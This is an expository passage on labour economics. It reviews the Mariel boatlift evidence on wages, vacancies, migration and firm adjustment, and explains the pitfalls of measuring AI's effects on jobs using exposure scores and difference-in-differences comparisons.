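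The practical difficulty is that a broad average can hide a large effect on a few people, while a narrow group gives noisy and fragile estimates. Some arithmetic helps to show when narrowing is worthwhile. Suppose a shock changes wages by $\delta$ for a share $s$ of workers and leaves the rest alone. In a survey of $N$ people whose wages have standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect divided by its standard error is

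$$\text{everyone: } \frac{s\,\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{affected group only: } \frac{\delta\sqrt{sN}}{\sigma}$$

Counting sampling error alone, an effect is $1/\sqrt{s}$ times easier to detect in the narrow group than in the whole workforce, where $s$ is the group's share of the workforce. Dropouts were 27 percent of Miami's workforce, so Borjas was right to look only at them, which made the effect about 1.9 times easier to detect.

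The gain disappears if the researcher then removes other people whom the shock affected. Going from Peri and Yasenov's 62 dropouts in the 1979 March data to Borjas's 17 multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{62/17}$, also about 1.9. If women and Hispanic workers competed with the refugees as much as the remaining men did, this second cut cancels the benefit of the first. It also adds a problem that the formula leaves out, because the Census Bureau designed its sample to represent broad categories of people, and the make-up of a small subgroup can change from year to year without anyone noticing.

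A researcher studying AI's effect on, say, young workers in exposed occupations also has to choose which workers to include. They can reduce the risk of a misleading result by defining the group before looking at its wages, reporting results for broader groups alongside it, and checking whether the group's make-up changed around the time of the shock.

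## How firms and workers in Miami adjusted to the new arrivals

Even if Card was right that wages in Miami barely moved, about 55,700 refugees had joined the city's labour force and had to go somewhere. Leaving aside deaths and ageing, the numbers for the working-age population must add up:

$$\text{arrivals} = \text{extra jobs} + \text{extra people without work} + \text{net departures}$$

A wage estimate doesn't show how the arrivals split between these three or how firms adjusted. Firm adjustment means the changes firms make in response to a shock, such as in hiring, equipment, methods, products or the division of tasks. To find out what happened, economists have used factory records, data on computer use, newspaper job advertisements and the census.

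### Products and methods

Trade theory describes one way a city could take in less-skilled workers without wages falling. Suppose a city makes clothing, which takes many less-skilled workers, and medical instruments, which take few, and sells both at prices set in national markets. When less-skilled workers arrive, clothing factories expand and draw some skilled workers away from the instrument makers, whose output shrinks. Each industry keeps its old mix of workers and its old wages, and the city sells the extra clothing to the rest of the country. Economists call this the Rybczynski theorem. In *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, a survey of research on immigration and labour markets, Dustmann and Schönberg (2025) report that there is little evidence for it.

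*How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (Lewis 2004) used confidential plant records from a government survey of manufacturers to compare Miami with cities whose mix of manufacturing had been changing in a similar way before the boatlift. After the boatlift, Miami's mix kept changing much as it did in those cities. Miami's industries instead took on Cuban workers in proportion to the growth in the city's Cuban workforce.

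Lewis then looked at computer use at work. Computers mostly make skilled workers more productive, so a firm with plenty of less-skilled applicants has less reason to buy them. After the boatlift, workers in Miami used computers less than workers in cities that had started with similar levels of computer-based employment. The refugees alone could have produced this gap, since people with little schooling seldom work with computers. But Lewis also found the gap among non-Hispanic workers in the same industry, occupation and education group, which suggests that firms had changed their methods. This is the best evidence of firm adjustment in Miami, though anything else that slowed the spread of computers there in the 1980s would have produced the same pattern.

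A small change in methods can protect wages quite well. In a model that Dustmann and Schönberg use, machines do the simpler tasks and workers do the more complex ones. When labour becomes plentiful and cheaper, firms give workers some of the tasks that machines used to do. If $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $I$ is the number of arrivals relative to the workforce, then

$$\text{wage effect} = \text{wage effect with fixed methods} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\frac{d\alpha}{dI}\right)$$

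Suppose capital's share starts at one third and falls by 0.8 percentage points after an 8 percent influx. Then $d\alpha/dI$ is −0.1 and the bracket equals 0.55, so nearly half of the wage fall disappears. A shift that small would be hard to detect in one city's data. The same reasoning applies when firms move tasks from skilled to less-skilled workers, which is closer to what Lewis describes.

In later work on American factories, Lewis found that a rise of one percentage point in the share of high-school dropouts at a plant reduced its adoption of machinery by about 6 percent, according to Monras (2021) in *Local Adjustment to Immigrant-Driven Labor Supply Shocks*. Borjas's figures imply that the boatlift raised dropouts' share of Miami's workforce from 27 to about 29.5 percent. If Miami's firms had responded like those factories, they would have adopted about 15 percent less machinery.

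### Job advertisements

In *Job Vacancies and Immigration*, Anastasopoulos, Borjas and colleagues (2021) looked for the boatlift's effect on hiring using the Help-Wanted Index. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, compiled the index by counting job advertisements in one newspaper in each of 51 metropolitan areas, using the *Miami Herald* for Miami. The index avoids the wage studies' tiny samples and leaves researchers fewer choices to make.

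Miami's index fell from 126 in December 1979 to 47 in December 1982. The recession caused much of this fall, as it cut advertising everywhere. The table shows how far Miami's index moved relative to other cities' indexes, compared with January 1975 to May 1980. The figures are percentages, converted here from logarithms. For the last column, the researchers first removed each city's short-run ups and downs.

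| Period | All other cities | Synthetic control | Synthetic control, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1980–82 | +3 | −21 | −16 |
| 1983–84 | −26 | −35 | −29 |
| 1985–86 | −39 | −36 | −27 |
| 1987–89 | −4 | +15 | 0 |

All three comparisons show a large fall that was over by the late 1980s, but its starting date differs among them. If refugees were filling jobs that firms would otherwise have advertised, the fall should have started quickly. It did relative to the synthetic control, which is more than three quarters San Antonio and Los Angeles. Relative to all other cities, the fall didn't start until 1983.

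The fall was also less exceptional than it first appears. Miami's index dropped by 52 percent between the year before the boatlift and 1985, more than any other city's, but Milwaukee's dropped by 47 percent without a boatlift. Miami's own history better supports a link between immigration and falling vacancies. *Job Vacancies, the Beveridge Curve, and Supply Shocks* (Anastasopoulos, Borjas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft, found that vacancies in Miami also declined within two or three years of the Cuban inflows of the early 1960s and of 1994–95. The riots and drug trade of 1980 can't explain those declines.

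The researchers transcribed 95,263 job advertisements from the *Herald* for 1978 to 1984 and used software to assign each one to an occupation, to see which kinds of vacancies had fallen. Blue-collar and service jobs made up about 38 percent of advertisements before the boatlift and about 30 percent in 1982. Their share fell by 6.7 percentage points (standard error 2.0) relative to newspapers in Boston, Minneapolis, New York and St. Louis. This drop and the 21 percent fall in all advertisements together imply that blue-collar and service vacancies fell by roughly 35 percent and other vacancies by about 13 percent, as one would expect from an influx of less-skilled workers.

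By 1983–84, however, the blue-collar share was back to normal, or about 3 points below it if newspapers are weighted by their number of advertisements. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from the old level. But total vacancies were still far below those in other cities, so the refugees' arrival explains the lost vacancies of 1981 and 1982 better than those of 1985.

Firms can advertise fewer jobs without hiring less, because a firm that fills its jobs within days has few open at any time. Anastasopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that Miami's firms were filling jobs faster. From 1980 to 1984, the firms advertised roughly a quarter less than firms elsewhere would have at the same unemployment rate. Advertisements in *El Nuevo Herald*, the *Herald*'s Spanish-language sister paper, fell by 70 percent between December 1979 and December 1982, which suggests that employers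 had not simply moved their advertisements to the Spanish-language press. The researchers could not rule out that firms were hiring through Cuban employees' friends and relatives. Either way, an unemployed local without such contacts would have had fewer advertised jobs to apply for.

Economic theory doesn't settle how to interpret the fall in vacancies. In the standard model of job search, more applicants make hiring easier, so firms post more vacancies at first. In another model, where workers and jobs are often in different places, vacancies per worker fall and stay lower. The researchers suggest that vacancies may have recovered because firms had bought equipment and created jobs to match the larger workforce, but they had no data on equipment.

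### Workers who left or changed jobs

Card suggested that some people might leave Miami or stay away because of the refugees, and Monras was the first to study this systematically. In the early 1980s, Miami gained about one low-skilled worker for each low-skilled Cuban who arrived. By 1990 the gain was only 0.6 workers per arrival, so people leaving or staying away had offset about 40 percent of the influx. The low-skilled share of the workforce stayed high until about 1985 and then declined.

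The decline began at about the time dropouts' wages started to recover, so lower wages may have led people to leave, and their departure may then have helped wages recover. But the size of the outflow depends on which cities Miami is compared with. Compared with all other cities, Miami kept most of its extra low-skilled workers through the late 1980s, while compared with Card's four cities it kept none.

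A falling low-skilled share could also mean that young people were staying in school longer. Monras checked this by comparing people born in Florida who were just under 18 in 1980 with those just over 18. The younger group could still change their plans. The gap in schooling between the two groups was no larger than in other states, which makes migration the more likely explanation.

Monras then used a model to divide the recovery in wages between migration and everything else. In the basic calculation, if 40 percent of the extra workers leave and wages respond in proportion to the number of workers, their departure reverses 40 percent of the fall in wages. Higher demand for labour has to account for the other 60 percent. In Monras's published model, which also includes rents, migration accounts for about half of the recovery in workers' living standards.

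In an earlier version, *Immigration, Internal Migration, and Technology Adoption*, Monras (2020) put technology's contribution to the recovery at 48 percent, with a range of 19 to 67 percent depending on how sharply wages respond to extra workers. That range is hard to justify. A sharper response makes the initial fall in wages larger, but it also enlarges both parts of the recovery in the same proportion, so their shares should not change.

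The label "technology" is also too specific. Monras did not measure technology, and the figure is simply the part of the recovery that migration does not explain. It could include the effects of new machines, consumer spending, changes in what Miami produced, or errors in the wage data. Data errors matter here because Monras used the same small sample of men as Borjas. If some of the low wages of 1985 were due to sampling noise, some of the recovery was too.

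Even the evidence that wages had recovered by 1990 is imprecise. Monras's paper assumes a 25 percent increase in low-skilled labour. For an increase of that size, its simplest census estimate for dropouts gives a 95 percent interval from wages about 14 percent lower to 5 percent higher.

Workers can also adjust by moving to a different kind of job in the same city. Peri and Sparber found in 2009 that where immigrants arrived, a larger share of natives worked in jobs involving abstract rather than routine tasks. Dustmann and Schönberg point out that this share can rise even if nobody moves into abstract work. If 50 natives do routine work and 50 do abstract work, and 20 of the routine workers lose their jobs and stop working, the abstract share rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. Two studies avoid this problem by following the same people over time. Foged and Peri found that natives did move into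 more abstract work, but Dustmann, Otten, Schönberg and Stuhler found no such moves.

### Spending, investment and output

The refugees also needed food, clothing and housing, which created work for other people. Bodvarsson, Van den Berg and Lewer re-examined the boatlift to estimate the refugees' demand as consumers. Most research on immigration treats new arrivals only as extra labour.

Spending alone probably can't explain why wages did not fall. Dustmann and Schönberg give an equation for real wages in an economy that sells only to its own residents. Setting the wage effect to zero shows how much demand must rise for each 1 percent increase in labour:

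$$\text{required rise in demand, in percent} = 1 + \lambda\tau$$

Here $\lambda$ is the percentage rise in the cost of capital when firms use 1 percent more of it, and $\tau$ is the percentage fall in sales when prices rise by 1 percent. Even if firms can get capital at a constant cost, so that $\lambda$ is zero, the newcomers have to add as much to demand as they add to the workforce for wages not to fall. If each refugee spent 60 percent as much as an average worker, their spending would cancel at most 60 percent of the fall in wages. A real city also trades with other places, so some of the spending would benefit workers there.

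The effect of added demand is easier to isolate when refugees cannot yet work, because they spend money without adding to the supply of labour. Dustmann and Schönberg describe two studies of Germany, where the law largely kept asylum seekers out of jobs at first. Auer and Götz found that the asylum seekers' arrival lowered local unemployment and created jobs, mostly in services, public administration and social work. Berbée and colleagues reached similar conclusions. Some of those jobs presumably came from public spending on the refugees rather than from the refugees' own purchases.

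Investment could matter more, because if firms can obtain as much capital as they want at the same cost, average wages need not fall once they have invested. Studies of other immigration episodes find that firms invest more, but Dustmann and Schönberg know of no study that directly estimates how easily a local economy can attract capital. The question may be unanswerable for Miami, because Monras found yearly figures on capital only for whole states.

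Jennifer Hunt, Pia Orrenius and Madeline Zavodny measured several of these outcomes together in a recent study of the roughly 6.5 million migrants who entered the United States outside the usual legal pathways from 2021 to 2024. Brown (2026), in *The economic legacy of the Biden immigration surge*, reports that each additional migrant added about 0.4 jobs, for a total of 1.6 million in the metropolitan areas in the study. The surge raised output in the average area by 1.5 percent and rents by 1.4 to 1.6 percent. It did not change the employment rate of native-born workers and raised their wages by 0.9 percent.

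Those gains are smaller for renters. For a household that spends a third of its income on rent, the rent increase offsets about half of the 0.9 percent gain. According to Brookings' *How the migration surge reshaped local economies*, the average wage across all workers fell even though the wages of US-born workers rose. This is probably because the newcomers earned less than the people already there.

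The surge came when employers in 2021 were struggling to fill jobs after the pandemic, which Zavodny called a really good time to absorb migrants, whereas the boatlift came just before a deep recession. Adjustment by firms would normally only return wages to their earlier level, so the rise in natives' pay needs another explanation. Orrenius suggested that natives and immigrants often do different jobs and make each other more productive.

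### What a null wage result means

A finding that wages did not change could mean that the shock had no effect, or that the economy adjusted to absorb it. The equation at the start of this section helps to distinguish between the two. Anastasopoulos and colleagues estimate that Miami's unemployment rate rose by 1.67 percentage points relative to similar cities. In a labour force of about 715,000, that is about 12,000 people, or roughly a fifth of the refugees who had joined it. Large-scale departures seem to have begun only around 1985, so unless many people gave up looking for work, most of the remaining four fifths must correspond to new jobs. This calculation is rough, but it fits Lewis's finding that industries across the city took on Cuban workers, so the influx did change Miami's economy even if wages did not change.

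It is harder to tell whether firms had to change their methods to hire so many people. If they could use additional less-skilled workers in the same way at almost the same wage, wages would have stayed flat from the beginning, and the use of machinery and computers would have changed little beyond what a larger workforce needed. If firms had to adapt, wages should have dipped at first and recovered as their methods changed. If they adapted very quickly, wages would not have dipped, and only data on their methods could show whether they had adapted.

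The late fall in wages that Borjas found fits neither explanation well, because firms had already had years to adapt by the mid-1980s. Monras suggests that the refugees may have needed a few years to learn English before they competed with local workers. Migration also can't explain why wages held up at first, because the low-skilled share of the workforce stayed high until the middle of the decade.

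American farms provide a clearer case. In the 1960s the US government ended the Bracero programme and excluded nearly half a million Mexican farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel found that conditions for American farm workers did not improve, partly because farms switched to methods that used more machinery. San later found that agricultural innovation had shifted towards saving labour. Someone who looked only at pay might have concluded that the Mexican workers had never affected the farm labour market. A study of AI that records wages but not what firms changed would have the same problem.

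Lewis's comparison of computer use is the closest evidence for Miami to the evidence on farm machinery. It makes it more likely that firms changed their methods to absorb the refugees than that the arrivals had no effect, but it doesn't show how much of the expected fall in wages those changes prevented. To measure that, researchers would need records of equipment and tasks from before and after 1980, for firms that hired many refugees and for similar firms that hired few.

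## What takes Miami's place when the shock is AI

To apply Card's method to AI, researchers have to find a substitute for each part of the Miami comparison. The table shows the usual choices.

| Part of the design | Miami in 1980 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 1980; most arrivals came within six weeks | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT; AI has kept improving since |
| Treated group | Workers in Miami | Occupations with high exposure, or firms that adopted AI |
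| Comparison group | Workers in four other cities | Occupations with low exposure, or firms that did not adopt AI |
| Size of the shock | About 7 percent more workers | No headcount; a score for each occupation, or a rate of use |
| Reason it is unrelated to other trends | Cuban politics caused it | The release date had nothing to do with hiring in any one occupation, but exposed occupations have much else in common |

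The comparison group is the hardest part to replace. ChatGPT reached almost every American worker at once, so no unaffected city can serve as a comparison, as Atlanta and Tampa did for Miami. Researchers instead compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little, or firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Exposed occupations are the closer counterpart of Miami because an occupation's exposure depends mainly on its tasks, while firms choose whether to adopt AI.

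### The date

ChatGPT's release, like Castro's announcement, came with little warning. But the boatlift was over within months, whereas AI has kept improving. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tasks leading models can complete half the time keep getting longer. Their length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. AI was also in use before the public noticed it in November 2022. Some programmers were already using GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, which went on general release that June.

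Interest rates are a bigger problem. The US Federal Reserve had started raising them eight months before ChatGPT's release, and there is no reason to expect them to affect programmers and builders equally. Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupation groups were to be claiming benefits each month. In the groups more exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. A regression that split the data at the release showed a large effect of exposure. Once the researchers let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the effect was no longer significant.

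This does not prove that AI had no effect. Rates stayed well above their early-2022 level while AI use spread, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. The early rise in risk is stronger evidence, because ChatGPT cannot have caused it. Card had a similar problem with the recession that followed the boatlift, but he could look for other cities with similar economies. It is much harder to find an occupation that AI can't do but that otherwise resembles programming.

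### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by a team at OpenAI. For these scores, human raters and a language model judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026).

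A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this and 0 if it could not. Tasks that would also need extra software, or the ability to interpret images, get partial credit $\delta$, which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half. The occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_i \pi_i \beta_i, \qquad \beta_i \in \{0, \delta, 1\}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight on task $i$, for instance its share of working time. Suppose people in some occupation spend 20 percent of their time on tasks that a chatbot could speed up alone, 40 percent on tasks that would need extra software, and the rest on tasks that AI could not speed up enough. The score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

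A researcher who calls every occupation that scores above 0.5 "treated" could move tens of millions of workers in or out of the treated group by changing $\delta$, the credit given to tasks that need extra software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, counted the American workers in these occupations under different values of $\delta$, using the same 2023 task ratings. They found 5.5 million with no credit for those tasks, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. No data can settle which count is right, because the answer depends on how much credit to give now for software that nobody has built yet.

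The ratings also depend on which AI model assigns them. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models apply the 2023 rules to identical tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports, for example, that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

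Different scoring rules may reduce the disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses an AI model to score tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewarded trial and error. Occupation scores from two other AI models had correlations of about 0.97 with the main model's. This means that the models rank occupations similarly, but their scores can still differ in level, and one model's average was 33 while the others' was 29. Agreement on rankings is enough for a study that compares the top and bottom of the list, but a study that needs to know the size of the shock also needs the models to agree on the scores themselves.

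### Scores based on actual use

Another approach is to look at what people use AI for. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory matched conversations with the company's Claude models to O\*NET tasks. Their score for task $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{\text{uses}_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times \alpha_i$$

A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the sample of work-related use and has an Eloundou rating of at least 0.5. The factor $\alpha_i$ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude.

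People use Claude mostly for tasks that the 2023 capability ratings also identified as suited to AI. Tasks rated 1 account for 68 percent of Claude use, and tasks rated 0 for only 3 percent. But AI appears less widespread when measured by usage than by capability. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to Anthropic's data have a usage score above zero. A task may score zero because AI can't help with it, because workers haven't tried AI for it, or because they use another product, as many lawyers do.

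Usage data are also weak in a before-and-after study because people decide to use AI after the shock has begun, partly in response to what is happening at work. If a firm freezes hiring and its remaining staff turn to Claude to keep up, the hiring freeze has caused the usage. The 2023 capability scores avoid this problem because the raters judged descriptions of tasks, not what workers had done with AI. Those scores may therefore give a cleaner comparison even if they describe today's AI badly.

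### What happens when only the score changes

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much the source of usage data affects the results. They took ten exposure measures based on conversations with Claude and Microsoft Copilot and ran the same regression with each, comparing employment in 2023 and 2024 with earlier years across 13.1 million yearly records of American workers. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. A rise in exposure of one standard deviation lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data on consumer use of Claude and by 0.22 points with the latest data.

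Some of the spread across the ten measures may also come from incomplete coverage, because five of them covered only about two thirds of the sample. The early and late consumer data did not have this problem, so it can't explain the gap between them.

Yin and Ogut also made two versions of the measure by combining the 2023 task ratings with Claude conversations, either from consumers or from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. At each of three dates, the consumer version showed a statistically significant fall in employment and the business version showed a rise. The rises were not statistically significant, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds.

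The likely reason for the differences is who uses each product. Computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4 percent of American jobs but produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business ones. Yin and Ogut corrected for this by dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation:

$$\psi_o = \frac{\text{occupation's share of conversations}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

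For computer occupations in the consumer data, $\psi_o$ is about 9.4. The correction shrank the employment estimate based on Anthropic's published score by 93 percent and the one based on Copilot by 42 percent.

The correction probably goes too far. If a score consists only of an occupation's share of conversations, dividing it by $\psi_o$ leaves the occupation's share of employment, which does not measure exposure to AI. The corrected version of Anthropic's score ranks customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers highest. These are all very large occupations, but employing many people does not make an occupation's work more exposed. The 93 percent figure is therefore better evidence that the original estimate is fragile than that 93 percent of it was wrong.

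### Comparing larger doses with smaller ones

Card's comparison cities received few refugees, but workers in lightly exposed occupations still received some AI. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, show what this means for the method. They use the same survey as Card and compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter, before and after November 2022. They write AI's capability in occupation $o$ at time $t$ as

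$$\ln A_{ot} = a_o + c_t + \kappa D_o P_t$$

where $D_o$ is 1 for the exposed quarter and $P_t$ is 1 after the release. The comparison works as long as $\kappa$ is positive, meaning that exposed occupations gained more AI than the others. But the subtraction removes whatever effect the common improvement $c_t$ had on both groups. If AI cut employment by 5 percent in exposed occupations and 2 percent in the rest, the estimate would be −3 points.

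Comparing a larger dose with a smaller one also needs a stronger assumption than comparing treated with untreated workers, as Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, show. Let $\tau_g(d)$ be the average effect of dose $d$ on group $g$. Group $H$ receives a high dose $h$ and group $L$ a low dose $l$. If both would have changed equally without AI, the difference-in-differences estimate equals

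$$\tau_H(h) - \tau_L(l) = \underbrace{\tau_H(h) - \tau_H(l)}_{\text{effect of the extra dose}} + \underbrace{\tau_H(l) - \tau_L(l)}_{\text{bias}}$$

Even if ordinary parallel trends holds, the estimate is biased when the same dose affects the two groups differently. In an invented example, a low dose raises nurses' employment by 2 percent because they spend less time on paperwork. A high dose lowers programmers' employment by 6 percent, and the low dose would have lowered it by 3 percent. The estimate is −6 − 2 = −8 points, although the extra dose lowered programmers' employment by only 3 points. The other 5 points are the difference between the low dose's effects on the two groups.

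Strong parallel trends is the assumption that the bias is zero, so that the low-dose group shows how the high-dose group would have fared with the low dose. Researchers cannot test it with data from before the shock, because every group's dose was zero then. Flat pre-trends show only that the groups moved together without AI.

A study can avoid the stronger assumption if some units are completely untreated, because it can compare units at each dose with them. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for ChatGPT's effect on grades in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*. They measured how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work that students could do with AI, and compared courses at every level with courses that had no such work. Few occupations would make as good an untreated comparison group. In Frank and colleagues'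 data, exposure across the 22 occupation groups ranges from 0.07 for construction and extraction to 0.74 for computing. Construction workers are nearly untreated, but they are a poor guide to what would have happened to programmers without AI.

Card used a graded design in a 1992 study of a federal minimum-wage increase that affected every state. He tested whether teenage employment changed more in states where more teenagers had been earning less than the new minimum. Most AI research resembles that study more than the boatlift study, and it also depends on the assumption of strong parallel trends.

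Many graded studies summarise the result as a single slope, the change in the outcome per unit of dose. This can mislead when the relationship between dose and outcome is not a straight line. In a 2025 draft, Callaway and colleagues re-examined a 1983 reform that ended a Medicare subsidy for hospitals' labour costs. They estimated that the reform raised capital per worker by about 18 percent, which was 50 percent more than the usual regression implied. An AI study could make the same error if, for example, firms cut a job only once AI can do most of its tasks.

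### A demand shock without a headcount

The boatlift increased Miami's labour supply by a roughly known amount, so Borjas could calculate an elasticity by dividing the change in wages by the increase in high-school dropouts in the workforce. Except for the demand that the refugees' own spending added, firms' demand for labour at a given wage stayed much the same, so any fall in wages showed how firms respond to extra workers.

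AI changes how much labour firms want at a given wage, and nobody can observe that change directly. Call it $a$, in percent, and use $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ for the elasticities of labour demand and supply, as before. Then

$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} = \frac{a}{\varepsilon - \eta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta L}{L} = \frac{\varepsilon\, a}{\varepsilon - \eta}$$

Suppose $\eta$ is −1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and AI cuts labour demand by 3 percent at any given wage. Wages then fall by 2 percent and employment by 1 percent. A researcher who sees only those two results can divide the employment change by the wage change and get 0.5. This is the elasticity of labour supply, which measures how workers respond to lower pay, not how firms respond to AI.

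To work back to the size of the shock, the researcher needs an elasticity of demand from somewhere else, such as a study of immigration:

$$a = \frac{\Delta L}{L} - \eta\,\frac{\Delta w}{w}$$

Borjas's estimates for Miami imply that $\eta$ is between about −0.67 and −2. With these values, the same fall in wages and employment could come from a cut in demand of between 2.3 and 5 percent. If Card was right that wages hardly moved, $\eta$ is far larger in magnitude, and so is the implied cut in demand. The unresolved dispute over Miami would therefore make the AI estimate uncertain even if firms' demand for programmers resembled their demand for high-school dropouts, which it may not.

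Dividing by an exposure score doesn't solve the problem, because a result such as "wages fell by 1 percent for every 10 points of exposure" depends on the scoring rules, and 10 points of exposure don't correspond to any number of workers.

Even the direction of the demand shock is uncertain. AI systems don't spend wages as the refugees did, but they can lower the cost of what an occupation produces, and customers may then buy more of it. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, combine these forces in a model of how workers move between occupations. In its simplest version, the change in the wage of occupation $o$ relative to occupation $n$ is

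$$\Delta \ln \frac{w_o}{w_n} = \frac{\sigma - \psi}{\kappa + \sigma - 1}\;\Delta \ln \frac{P_o}{P_n}$$

Here $P$ is the cost of producing the occupation's output, $\sigma$ measures how easily machines replace its workers, $\psi$ how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and $\kappa$ how readily workers change occupation. (These $\psi$ and $\kappa$ are unrelated to the ones above.)

Carpena and Galle use 1.34 for $\psi$, let $\sigma$ range from 0.9 to 3 across occupations, and use 2.9 for $\kappa$ in their illustration. If AI lowers an occupation's relative cost by 10 percent, its relative wage falls by about 3.5 percent when $\sigma$ is 3 and rises by about 1.7 percent when $\sigma$ is 0.9. If $\sigma$ equals $\psi$, the relative wage does not change, however large the cost reduction. A similar formula applies to immigration, with immigrants in place of machines, but researchers can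 at least count the immigrants who arrive.

### Relative effects and aggregate effects

A difference-in-differences estimate measures a relative effect, the change in one group compared with the change in another. Most people who ask what AI is doing to jobs want to know the aggregate effect, the change in the whole economy. An invented economy with 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed jobs shows how the two can differ completely.

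| What AI does | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Estimate | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves jobs to unexposed occupations | 950 (−5%) | 1,050 (+5%) | −10 points | 2,000 (no change) |
| Destroys exposed jobs only | 950 (−5%) | 1,000 (no change) | −5 points | 1,950 (−2.5%) |
| Destroys jobs in both groups | 950 (−5%) | 950 (−5%) | 0 | 1,900 (−5%) |

The estimate is largest when total employment does not change and zero when the most jobs disappear. If $s$ is the exposed share of jobs, $\hat{\delta}$ the estimate and $b$ the effect of AI on the comparison group, then

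$$\text{aggregate effect} = b + s\,\hat{\delta}$$

The subtraction gives $\hat{\delta}$ but removes $b$. Card could reasonably treat $b$ as close to zero, but a researcher studying AI cannot, because workers who lose exposed jobs look for other jobs, and cheaper services leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere.

Carpena and Galle call the resulting wage changes in other occupations ripple effects, and they simulated their size for language models. They started from an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25.1 percent faster, and scaled this gain by each occupation's exposure. In the simulation, real wages rise by 3.5 percent for scientific technicians, who are highly exposed, and by 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers, who are not. A difference-in-differences study of this simulated economy would estimate an effect of −1.3 percentage points on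 technicians' wages, which a reader could easily mistake for a pay cut even though their wages rise.

Employment shows the ripple effects more clearly. The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 percent, while the share of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5 percent. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of about −4 points, with more than a third of it due to growth in the comparison group. The wage gains follow largely from the assumed rise in productivity, so they are not evidence that AI has raised anyone's pay. But the gap between the relative and the aggregate effect would remain if the assumed rise were smaller.

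Ripple effects bias wage and employment estimates in opposite directions. When displaced workers move into comparison occupations, they push wages down there too, so the estimate understates the harm to wages in exposed occupations. They also raise employment in the comparison group, which makes the loss of exposed jobs look larger than it is. If workers could switch occupations freely, wages would change equally everywhere, and the estimated wage effect would be zero however much overall pay had changed.

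Most workers who leave an exposed occupation are likely to move into the occupations most similar to it. Using census data from 2000 to 2007, Carpena and Galle found that people generally moved more easily within routine work, or within non-routine work, than between the two. Older workers moved least easily, although the estimates are imprecise. Using similar occupations as the comparison group makes parallel trends more believable, but these occupations also have the largest spillovers. Comparing programmers with builders would reduce the spillovers, but then interest rates, the end of the pandemic or a housing slump could easily produce a difference unrelated to AI.

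## How the length of the observation window changes the estimate

Even with a good comparison group, a difference-in-differences estimate depends on when the researcher stops measuring. After an influx of workers, the effect on wages should be largest at the start and shrink as firms adjust. AI mostly affects jobs through the changes firms make, so its effect should start near zero and grow as they make them. An observation window long enough to measure the effect of an influx of workers can therefore end before most of AI's effect appears.

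### Wages before and after firms invest

Take an economy that produces output $Y$ from capital $K$ and labour $L$:

$$Y = K^a L^{1-a}$$

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output:

$$w = (1-a)\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^a$$

The wage therefore depends only on capital per worker. Borjas estimated that the boatlift raised Miami's labour force by 8.4 percent. If $a$ is 1/3 and firms have not yet bought new equipment, the average wage is multiplied by $1.084^{-1/3} = 0.973$, a fall of about 2.7 percent. Once capital has also grown by 8.4 percent, capital per worker and the wage return to their original levels, so estimates of −2.7 percent and zero can both be correct if they are for different dates.

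Full recovery requires that firms can get the extra capital without paying more for it. If using 1 percent more capital raises its cost by $\lambda$ percent, then in the model that Dustmann and Schönberg use, each 1 percent of extra labour changes the average wage by

$$-\frac{a\lambda}{1-a+\lambda} \text{ percent}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the long-run effect on wages is zero, but when $\lambda$ is 1, the 8.4 percent influx still lowers wages by about 1.6 percent after firms have finished investing.

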